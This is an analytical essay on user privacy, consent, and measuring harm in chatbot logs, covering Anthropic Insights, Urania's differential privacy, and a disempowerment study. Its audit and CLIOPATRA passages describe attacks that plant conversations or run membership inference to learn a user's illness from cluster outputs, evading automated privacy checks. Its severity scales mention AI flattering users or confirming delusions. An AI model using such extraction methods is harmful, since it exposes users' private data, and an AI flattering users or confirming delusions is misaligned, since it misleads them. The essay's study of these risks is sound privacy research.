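Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (AI, Ethics, and Society conference, 2025). Of these users, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for emails but smaller than for phone calls. Nearly half had still asked ChatGPT about their health.

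Each participant then read 30 short scenarios, or vignettes, in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate each data use was on a scale from 0 to 100. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, the country, the purpose, the type of conversation, whether anyone had asked or informed the user, whether the data were anonymous, and whether software had removed identifying details. Because these varied independently, the researchers could estimate how each one affected the ratings.

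Collecting data without telling the user lowered the score by about 4 points compared with asking for consent. Leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2 points, and failing to anonymise the data lowered it by 1.4. The data's recipient and purpose made no detectable difference, so participants were no more accepting of research into AI's risks to society than of personalised advertising.

Tran and colleagues conclude that users care most about procedural safeguards such as consent, but their results support a weaker claim. The baseline scenario, which included all three safeguards, scored only about 41, below the midpoint of the scale, and removing all three would lower its score by only 7.5 points. Scenarios in which users were informed also scored almost the same as those in which they were asked for consent, which suggests that people objected mainly to secrecy. The wording may have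 contributed to this small difference, because the scenarios that mentioned a request for consent did not state that the user had agreed.

### Third parties, minors and users in crisis

Dana's brother hasn't consented to anything, but her request contains his name and her side of the quarrel. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring they have the right to share what they enter, so in practice Dana decides for him. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation that obtains someone's data indirectly must normally inform that person. Researchers are exempt if this would take disproportionate effort. The exemption makes sense here, because the company would have to work out who the brother is and reveal to him that Dana had written about him.

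AI agents make consent harder to obtain because they can receive other people's messages directly. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, Borges and Gill (2026) describe an agent that Borges built and added to his group chats for two months. One friend was hurt that the agent had not reacted to a photo of her baby. Nobody had explained to her that the photo was now in a memory store belonging to one member of the group. Borges and Gill argue that agreeing to an agent's presence is different from agreeing to let it process the group's messages. Their evidence is one home-made agent and twelve interviews, so it does not show how common such misunderstandings are, but the distinction applies to any agent with access to a shared conversation.

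Anthropic tries to detect minors and remove them from Claude, while OpenAI lets a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's decide whether it may train on the teenager's conversations. The parent has this control even if the teenager is writing about the parent, and the arrangement doesn't cover teenagers without linked accounts. Ethics committees usually require both a parent's permission and the child's agreement. US rules allow a committee to waive the parent's permission where it would not protect the child, for instance in research on abuse.

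A user in crisis cannot properly weigh a request for consent, and showing one could interrupt the help. Companies act on danger without waiting for consent, and Anthropic's policy lists protecting the safety of users and others as a purpose in its own right. This purpose justifies responding to a crisis, but not necessarily studying it afterwards. A researcher could ask for consent some weeks later, as doctors sometimes do after emergency treatment, but would miss people who had since quit the product or died.

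Researchers can also ask for consent too early. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *Chatbot Confessions*, analysed 100,342 publicly shared chats and found private disclosures that created a privacy risk in 8% of them. In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation, compared with 25% if they had been spread evenly. Someone who consents before a conversation starts therefore doesn't know what she is agreeing to share. People who donate existing logs can at least look through them first.

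Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for conversations about health and other sensitive topics, with no training, fast deletion and very limited staff access. This would protect users, but it could remove conversations about the most serious harms from the sampling frame. He allows narrow safety exceptions that the company would define in advance. The effect on sampling would depend heavily on whether these exceptions covered aggregate research.

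### Requirements under the GDPR

The GDPR requires every use of personal data to have one of six legal bases, including consent. Google relies on its contract with the user when it processes data to answer questions, and on "legitimate interests" for research that improves its services and benefits the public. To use legitimate interests, a company must show that the processing is necessary and that the user's interests do not override its own. The user also has a right to object. Anthropic lists "scientific research" beside legitimate interests as its basis for research other than training. Research is not one of the six bases, so Anthropic still has to weigh its interests against the user's.

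Legitimate interests are not enough for *special-category data*, which include data about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the restriction can cover an entire dataset if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them. Chat logs usually mix the two. A study of harm may also create sensitive data, since labelling a conversation as suicidal records information about the user's health.

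One exception is explicit consent. A training switch that is on by default cannot provide this, because the same court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. Another exception covers scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law, so the same study could be lawful in one member state and legally doubtful in another.

The GDPR also limits the reuse of data for purposes other than the one they were collected for. Companies may generally reuse data for scientific research, with safeguards. Using research data for other purposes is harder to justify. For example, if an analyst studying harassment finds a threatening user and passes the name to the team that bans accounts, the research data become evidence against that person. A study plan should settle in advance whether this can happen, and the consent form should mention it.

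The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Information is anonymous if nobody could identify a person from it by means reasonably likely to be used, and deleting names is often not enough. A count of 4,000 users who regretted a message would normally be anonymous. But if a company reports 12 distressed users in a small town, and then 11 after excluding the town's only school, readers can work out that one distressed user was connected with the school, and a colleague might guess who.

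Whether data counts as anonymous can also depend on who holds it. In 2025, the Court of Justice held that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone, while remaining personal data for the organisation that holds the key. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has been drafting guidelines on anonymisation in 2026, so the detailed criteria may change. Even when the published result is anonymous, the company needs a legal basis for processing the personal data used to produce it.

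### Court orders and deleted chats

Promises to delete data usually contain an exception for legal obligations. Such an obligation arose in May 2025, when a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, as part of a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. OpenAI had been telling users that it removed deleted chats within 30 days. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

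The publishers also asked to search 120 million logged conversations, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million, according to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. The publishers say OpenAI removed so much text from this sample that the court called it unusable. They also allege that the company had assembled about 78 million de-identified conversations for its own use before the lawsuit began.

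In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and concealing its search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. On 2 November, OpenAI and the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

A user who deleted a painful conversation in June 2025 may therefore have left a copy on OpenAI's servers for months or years. The order did not help harm researchers, because OpenAI held the preserved chats separately for legal purposes. Researchers who collect logs themselves could face a similar order, so they should not promise unconditional deletion. They can reduce the risk by keeping the text only as long as they need it.

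### Whether aggregate research needs separate consent

There is a good case for publishing aggregate figures about harm without asking each user. If nobody reads the individual conversations and the result is a count over thousands of people, each user runs little risk. The research may also protect people who never had an account, such as users' relatives. US ethics rules allow a committee to waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the study would be impracticable without it.

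Many users would still object. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors reviewed millions of chats without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Participants in Tran and colleagues' survey did not find sharing chats more acceptable when the purpose was research into AI's risks. On average they doubted that their chats would stay private, but that is a poor defence of using them, because people can expect something and still think it wrong. A better defence is that every scenario in the survey involved sharing conversations with someone, so the survey doesn't show how users would judge software that counts topics and publishes totals.

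In Facebook's emotional contagion study, published in 2014, researchers hid some positive or negative posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012 to see whether the users' own posts became gloomier or more cheerful. The effect was tiny, but the study provoked a large public reaction. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and journalists discovered that Facebook had added "research" to that policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University's ethics board had not reviewed the experiment because Facebook ran it for its own purposes.

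The comparison is only partly fair, because counting harms in existing logs changes nothing that users see. It fits better when a company shows a new crisis message to half its users and compares the results. Such a test needs ethics review even if its purpose is safety. For aggregate counts, a plain notice inside the product and an easy way to object seem sufficient, especially as participants in the survey rated being informed roughly as favourably as being asked for consent. The case for separate consent is much stronger when staff read transcripts or connect them to a named person's survey answers.

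### How asking for consent changes the sample

Asking for consent causes selection bias if harmed users agree at a different rate from other users. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 users, 200 have been harmed. Under an opt-out, 30% of the harmed users and 10% of the others refuse. Under an opt-in, 8% of the harmed users and 20% of the others agree.

| | Everyone | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
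| Harmed users | 200 | 140 | 16 |
| Other users | 9,800 | 8,820 | 1,960 |
| Measured rate | 2% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Possible true rate | 2% | 1.4% to 11.8% | 0.2% to 80.4% |

For a rare harm, the measured rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of harmed users who agree and divided by the share of other users who agree. If 40% of the harmed users opted in instead of 8%, the measured rate would be 3.9%. The last row gives the range if the researcher assumes nothing about the missing users. The extremes are implausible, but they show how much more an opt-in study depends on assumptions.

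Little direct evidence shows which way consent biases studies of chatbot users. WildChat's high share of toxic conversations doesn't establish the direction, because Mollaeefar and colleagues attribute it to free, anonymous access. Medicine has better evidence. A 2009 *BMJ* review by Kho and colleagues found that patients who let researchers use their medical records often differed from those who refused, but not in any consistent direction, so researchers can't apply a standard correction.

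Researchers can test for the problem by randomly varying the invitation. Suppose 20% of users accept a standard invitation and 0.8% of them report harm, while 40% accept one that offers more money and 1.2% of them report harm. If the payment itself doesn't change what people report, the additional participants must have a rate of about 1.6%. That would suggest that reluctant users are harmed more often, and that those who would refuse both invitations may be harmed more often still.

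If researchers ask for consent at sign-up, before any harm has occurred, the harm can't cause a user to refuse. But a user who is harmed later may withdraw consent because of it. Researchers should delete the user's conversation if asked, though they can still publish how many people withdrew and at what stage.

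## Analysing conversations without staff reading them

The case for counting harms without asking each user depends on no person reading the conversations, so companies have models read them and give researchers only the totals. This protects users, but it makes errors hard to detect and can hide the harms a study is looking for.

### Anthropic Insights, step by step

Anthropic's tool for this kind of analysis is Anthropic Insights, which it called Clio until 2026. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the version that three outside research groups used in a pilot. Suppose a study's random sample includes the conversation in which Dana asked for a message to her brother and then for a firmer one.

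A model first reads the transcript and answers questions that researchers wrote in advance. Anthropic calls each question a *facet*. One facet in the original study covered the user's overall request, and researchers prompted the model to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For Dana, the answer might be that the user wanted a firm message to a sibling about the care of an elderly parent. Other facets produce a category or a number, such as the language or the count of messages, and the software tallies these.

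To group open-ended answers, a second model converts each one into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called *k-means* then sorts the embeddings into *k* groups, or clusters. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because they would help organised abusers work out how much activity could escape notice.

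The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It also merges some small clusters, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads a sample of the answers and writes a short name and description. In the 2024 version, the sample contained 50 answers from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, to help the model describe what set the cluster apart. Finally, a model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the software deletes those that score below 3.

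| Stage | What it contains of Dana's conversation |
|---|---|
| Transcript | Her request, both drafts, her brother's name, their father's illness |
| Answer to the facet | "Draft a firm message to a sibling about the care of an elderly parent" |
| Embedding | 768 numbers |
| Cluster | One of 640 similar answers |
| Published result | "Write difficult messages to relatives", 640 conversations |

The published result does not show that Dana rejected a milder draft. To measure how often users do this, a researcher would have to add a facet for it before the run. But runs are cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations in 2024 at about $49.

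### How accurate the descriptions are

To check the model's summaries, Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. In long conversations about several topics, the model sometimes left out requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. Staff also found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster.

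Tamkin and colleagues generated about 19,500 artificial conversations on known topics, and the tool assigned 94% of them to the right one. On a second set about harmful topics, the figure was 84%. They attribute part of the drop to the model that wrote the conversations, which tended to be evasive about such subjects.

All these figures concern what a conversation was about. A study of harm also needs judgements, such as whether the chatbot made a quarrel worse or the user was in distress. Anthropic warns that the original tests did not cover questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and that nobody should cite the published accuracy figures to support answers to those questions.

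### OpenAI's fixed labels

OpenAI used a different method in its study of ChatGPT. An internal tool called Privacy Filter removed identifying details from each sampled message, and models then assigned labels from fixed lists, the longest of which had 333 categories. Chatterji and colleagues explain that most of the labelling models also received the ten preceding messages because a message often makes no sense alone. If the sample contained Dana's "make it firmer", the earlier messages would show that she was writing to her brother, and the labels would probably be "personal writing or communication", "doing" and "not work".

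The same labels would fit a birthday greeting. OpenAI's list has a separate category for relationships and personal reflection, which covered 1.9% of messages. A researcher studying family conflict who looked only in that category would miss Dana's conversation.

Fixed labels are better than open-ended clusters for measuring trends, because a category keeps its definition from one month to the next. Two runs of Anthropic Insights on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster can grow or shrink when nothing has changed. Fixed labels also cannot contain a user's words, but they cover only what someone thought of in advance. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended clusters for learning what each category contains. A harm study could also use clusters first to discover an unexpected problem, and then add a label to count it.

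OpenAI relied on a minimum group size to protect information about users' jobs. A vendor matched a subset of users to public employment data inside a restricted system, which returned no figure for any group of fewer than 100 people. If the data included 99 anaesthetists, the system would suppress their figure or merge them into a broader group such as medical professionals.

### Differential privacy

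Minimum group sizes do not prevent every leak. In the earlier small-town example, the drop from 12 distressed users to 11 exposed one person. *Differential privacy* addresses this by adding random noise, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a published result.

Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that only one of them contains Dana's conversation. A procedure *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair, whichever of the two comes first, and for every set of possible results *E*,

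Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

In words, no result can be much more likely with Dana's conversation than without it. Epsilon (ε) determines how much more likely, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The table shows what different values of ε mean when δ is zero, for someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana's conversation is in the data.

| ε | Largest ratio, exp(ε) | Highest possible belief after seeing the result |
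|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 21 | 1.3 billion | Almost 100% |

To protect privacy when publishing a count, an analyst can add a random whole number *x* whose probability is proportional to exp(−ε|*x*|). At ε = 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is enough to make counts of 11 and 12 hard to tell apart. Lowering ε to 0.1 strengthens privacy but raises the standard deviation to about 14. A count of 4,000 would still be accurate to within about 1%, but a count of 12 would be useless, so strong privacy most limits the study of rare harms.

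Each release also weakens the protection, because the epsilons add up. If a company publishes twelve monthly figures at ε = 1 and the same person can affect all of them, that person's total ε is 12.

### How Urania applies it to conversations

Tamkin and colleagues thought formal privacy guarantees were difficult to apply to Clio because it produces written descriptions. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google Research, 2025) avoids this difficulty by having a model write the descriptions from keywords alone.

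Like Clio, their system embeds a summary of each conversation. Its clustering algorithm limits how much any one conversation can influence the cluster centres. The system then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to each keyword's count and keeps the keywords with the highest totals. For Dana's cluster, these might be "family", "caregiving" and "writing".

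The last model receives only these keywords. Processing a differentially private result preserves the privacy guarantee as long as the original data isn't used again, so the guarantee would hold even if this model followed none of its privacy instructions.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania with a *membership-inference* attack, an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in the data. They created 99 artificial conversations on general topics and one sensitive conversation about health. They included the sensitive one in half of 200 runs, and in every run they measured how closely any published description resembled it. They scored the attack by its AUC, the probability that a random run with the sensitive conversation shows a closer resemblance than a random run without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified version of Clio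 without differential privacy.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) presents this as evidence of significantly stronger protection. The evidence is thin because, with 100 runs of each kind, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The test also used ε = 21, at which the formal guarantee offers almost no protection, and a simplified Clio without the real system's minimum cluster sizes and privacy scoring. Urania's mathematical proof is a better argument for it, but the proof guarantees meaningful protection only at much lower values of ε.

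Lower epsilon values make the results much less useful. At the loosest setting in the main comparison, where the steps' epsilons total about 17, Urania's descriptions covered 72% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. At the strictest, with a total of about 5, they covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

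Models used as judges still chose Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would be more likely to notice the missing detail. That detail can be essential to a study of harm, because "family communication" could describe a bitter quarrel or a holiday greeting.

Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, not to each person. If Dana had ten conversations in the data, the limit for all ten together would be ten times ε.

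### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic Insights has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, so the evidence that it protects privacy comes from tests. In 2024, a model rated about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations as containing private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. But the tool uses the same kind of automated check to remove unsafe descriptions, so the test results would also leave out anything such checks tend to miss.

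In 2026, Anthropic had the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London try to identify people from the clusters the company planned to publish from the pilot. It also gave the lab a *threat model*, a document that defines who might attack, with what resources, and what counts as success. In the version that Anthropic later updated and published, the attacker is a competent outsider who knows how the method works and can use anything publicly available, including the most capable AI models.

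The attacker succeeds by linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, or by learning something sensitive about a person, a small group or an organisation. Narrowing a cluster down to a few candidates can be enough. Anthropic would be much more concerned if an attacker narrowed a cluster down to twenty people when its topic was ending a relationship than when it was swimming.

The Imperial team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and could request more. According to Anthropic, the team could not reidentify any user or find any violation of the threat model. The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive to that project. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

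The audit is good evidence that a reader would struggle to identify anyone from these particular clusters, which Anthropic's staff had already reviewed. It is weaker evidence about attackers who can influence the data. Anthropic considered whether someone could plant conversations to expose another user and judged this impractical, because the attacker would not know when a study was sampling and most planted conversations would never enter the sample.

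Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute this judgement in *CLIOPATRA*. They ran a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations and showed that such an attacker could sometimes learn a targeted user's illness from the published descriptions. The automated privacy check flagged none of the leaks. When the copy used Claude models, the attack succeeded for 26% of targets in a dataset of 1,000 conversations and 2% in one of 100,000.

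Each pilot study used about 250,000 conversations from a much larger pool, so a real attack would probably be even harder. But Annamalai and colleagues point out that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know about a study in advance, and the number of such people will grow as Anthropic expands access. Differential privacy made the attacker's conclusions much less reliable, even at the weak setting of ε = 25.

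### What models can infer from anonymised logs

Removing names and personal details from a log protects people much less than publishing only totals. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They deleted messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender, religion or family role, then asked Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, to guess each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages.

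The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity and reach 1 for perfect guesses. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model got someone's country or gender right, it had usually settled on the answer within the first 5% of their history.

People's countries may have been easier to guess than the score suggests. Many of the Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, which revealed where they were from. Zaman and Garimella also seem to have used their place-name detection software only in a separate analysis, so city names may have remained in the logs.

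The study tested whole message histories, so it does not show that anyone could recognise Dana in a cluster of 640 conversations. It is more relevant to the data that companies hold before they aggregate it, such as OpenAI's filtered messages and the individual summaries in Anthropic Insights. These can still reveal a lot about the writer, so access to them needs to be as restricted as access to the originals.

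The model's mistakes matter too, because a company might use such guesses to find out which groups are harmed most. It correctly identified only half of the women, often taking technical questions as a sign that the user was male. It recognised 53% of the Pakistani users and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

Suppose a harm affected 4% of the women in this study and 1% of the men. The model's errors would make the rate appear to be about 3.3% among those it labelled women and 1.6% among those it labelled men, so a fourfold difference would look like a twofold one. An analysis of people over 45 would have included no one over that age.

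### Harms that the protections hide

When a cluster description looks wrong, outside researchers cannot read the conversations to check it. In the pilot, Anthropic removed all of the Oxford group's results for one facet because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Such problems are common with questions about harm, because a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when there is none.

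Even with a good question, the descriptions tend to exaggerate. In Anthropic's example, ordinary legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic's own prompts add to the exaggeration by favouring names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Dana's cluster could be named "Write hostile messages to relatives" even if most of the messages were mild, and a reader would have no way of knowing.

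The pilot's researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations are public. This can reveal badly worded questions, but it doesn't measure how accurate the model's answers are for Claude's own users. To measure that, a company could ask a random sample of its users to let people read their conversations, then compare the readers' judgements with the model's. The sample would be subject to consent bias, but the comparison would still provide an error rate for the model's judgements of those users' conversations.

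Minimum cluster sizes can hide rare harms. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a study of 250,000 would contain about 25 cases. If the minimum were 50, the software would drop these cases or merge them with others, even if it had put them all in the same cluster. A minimum of 200 would hide anything rarer than one conversation in 1,250. Anthropic's plan to raise its minimums after the audit will make its tool less sensitive to serious but uncommon harm.

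Clustering can also hide harm within a larger topic. Each conversation goes into only one cluster per facet, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If Dana mentioned her regret at the end of a long exchange about recipes, the conversation would probably go into a cooking cluster.

Anthropic's safety staff face fewer of these restrictions. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these staff run the tool without minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and that authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Safety staff have used it to find networks of accounts producing spam. The company may therefore hold evidence of rare harms that does not appear in its published research.

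Researchers also cannot use Anthropic Insights to follow one person over time, because the tool does not support longitudinal research and each study draws a new random sample from its own period. If a study samples one conversation in 400, the chance that it includes both Dana's request and a separate conversation about her regret is one in 160,000. Even then, the output would not connect the two. The same limit applies to emotional dependence that develops over months, where each conversation might seem harmless.

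This limitation is specific to the design of Anthropic's tool. OpenAI's study labelled several messages from the same user without anyone reading them. A company could label all of each user's conversations over several months inside its own systems, and publish only the number of people who asked for help with a message and later regretted sending it. It would have to keep each person's labels together until the count was finished, and that record would be more sensitive than any single conversation.

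## Estimating how often harm appears in conversations

To count a harm, a researcher has to define it, divide it into levels of severity, write instructions for a model to assign those levels, and test the model's labels against human judgement. Sharma and colleagues did this in January 2026 for one kind of harm, using about 1.5 million conversations that users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, held in one week of December 2025. They published their prompts and test results, so readers can see where the numbers might be wrong.

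### From a harm to a severity scale

The harm is *situational disempowerment*. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

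- *Reality distortion potential*: the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, for instance because the AI confirms a conspiracy theory.
- *Value judgement distortion potential*: the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to a relative.

They also rated four *amplifying factors*, which are not harmful in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. These are emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, treating it as an authority, and vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis. All seven scales have four levels. The table summarises two of them.

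| Level | Reality distortion potential | Action distortion potential |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | AI helps with low-stakes or technical tasks, or helps the user clarify goals |
| Mild | AI flatters the user or lets minor errors pass | User asks for direction on minor decisions |
| Moderate | AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | User regularly delegates some significant decisions |
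| Severe | AI confirms delusions or gives fabricated information | User hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Dana's request for a message to her brother would probably count as mild or moderate action distortion, because she delegated only one message. The scale measures how much a user delegates, so a message that ends a family relationship can rank below a long, harmless conversation in which someone asks what to do about everything from dinner to a job offer. A reader who looks only at the rate of severe cases will miss cases like Dana's.

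To develop the scales, Sharma and colleagues first had a model summarise user-rated conversations, with attention to power and authority, and clustered the summaries to see what kinds of behaviour occurred. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 invent examples and interview a researcher about how severe each one was, until the model judged that the boundaries between levels were clear.

The classifier prompt for reality distortion contains a definition, the four levels with examples, and a long list of rules for borderline cases. It excludes role-play that the user knows is fiction but includes confident claims about what another person thinks. The label would therefore apply if the chatbot had told Dana that her brother was definitely trying to avoid his share of the work. Higher stakes raise the level, and the prompt classes financial decisions as high-stakes if they involve more than $10,000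 or 20% of someone's assets. Frequency also matters, and one instance every five to ten messages counts as a high density. The classifier has to weigh these factors without a formula, so two careful readers could assign different levels to the same conversation.

The classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, also has to rely on its own knowledge of the scientific consensus. It is closely related to the models in the conversations, so if it shares one of their factual errors, it would label the false claim as accurate.

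### Screening and agreement with human labels

Running a large model with several long prompts on every conversation would be expensive, so a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as coding help. Of 1,499,397 conversations, 110,233 (7.35%) remained. Haiku also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because Sharma and colleagues did not think an AI should empower such users. This exclusion makes sense for a study of disempowerment, but it leaves out much of the harm that users do to others.

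To test the screener, both it and the full classifier were run on 5,000 rated conversations. The screener discarded 12% of those that the full classifier labelled moderate or severe on any scale. If it lost severe cases at the same rate, a measured prevalence of 0.076% would correspond to a true one of about 0.086%, a small correction. But the screener let through 21.6% of the rated conversations and only 7.35% of ordinary ones. The two sets therefore differ a lot, and the screener may have lost a different share of relevant cases in the main study.

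In a smaller comparison with human judgement, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. The conversations were in English, had been rated by their users, and included a deliberately high share of apparently severe cases. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the human's level exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched exactly 76% of the time but came within one level only 90% of the time, which is why the researchers preferred Opus.

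Agreement within one level does not validate a rate of severe cases, because a moderate conversation that the classifier labels severe still counts as agreement. In the chart accompanying Anthropic's summary of the study, moderate reality distortion potential appears in about one conversation in 245, more than five times as often as severe. If the classifier labelled one in ten moderate cases as severe, these errors would make up over half of the severe rate.

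Fifty conversations are too few to rule out that most of the severe cases were false positives. By the rule of three, even a classifier that made no errors on 50 conversations could have an error rate of up to 6%. If it wrongly labelled just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe reality distortion, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the roughly 1,140 the study found in total. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as high-precision estimates.

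### Rates of potential harm

The rates below come from the same summary and chart by Anthropic. In percentages, severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

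Action distortion is the most common of the three at the mild and moderate levels and the rarest at the severe level. Many people ask for a finished message or a decision, but few show in a single conversation the delegation across many areas of life that the severe level requires. A company or journalist could therefore truthfully call action distortion either the biggest or the smallest problem of the three, depending on which level they cite.

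About one conversation in 300 involved severe user vulnerability, which was more common than any severe form of distortion. Vulnerability describes the user's circumstances, not the AI's behaviour, so it belongs in a separate count.

With about 1,140 cases of severe reality distortion, the sampling error is about 6% of the rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the classifier, and a larger sample would not reduce it. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. They expect rates to differ between products, because the models behave differently and attract different users.

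### Correcting for classifier error

In the earlier example of a classifier with 99% specificity, only 8% of flagged conversations were harmful. When harm is this rare, most flags are still wrong at 99.5% specificity. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, a true prevalence of 0.1%, and that the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. It flags 900 of the harmful conversations and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 15% of these 5,895 flags are correct, and the flagged rate is 0.59%, nearly six times the true prevalence.

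If researchers know the classifier's error rates, they can work backwards. Let *p* be the true prevalence and *f* the share of conversations flagged. The flags consist of true cases that the classifier caught and harmless conversations that it mistook for cases:

*f* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

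*p* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.000895 / 0.895, which is 0.1%. The formula gives the true rate exactly because the example uses the exact error rates. The next table uses the same 5,895 flags and sensitivity but changes the assumed specificity by a tenth of a percentage point.

| Assumed specificity | Expected false flags if no conversation were harmful | Estimated prevalence |
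|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 4,000 | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 5,000 | 0.10% |
| 99.4% | 6,000 | −0.01% |

The estimate doubles at the higher specificity and becomes negative at the lower one. A negative prevalence is impossible, and here it means that a classifier with 99.4% specificity would be expected to produce more than 5,895 flags from harmless conversations alone. Sensitivity affects the estimate far less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise it only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

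Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 19,000 harmless conversations that people have read and labelled. Even then, the uncertainty range for prevalence would run from below zero to twice the true value. Researchers also have to draw these conversations from the traffic they want to study, because specificity measured on one set of conversations may not apply to another. A classifier may, for example, misclassify conversations about fiction far more often than those about spreadsheets.

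Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations is usually more efficient. If people read 1,000 of the 5,895, they will find about 153 real cases, which gives a precision of 15.3% with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Applying that range to all the flags gives between 770 and 1,030 true cases, for about a twentieth of the reading. Dividing by the classifier's sensitivity then adds the cases it missed.

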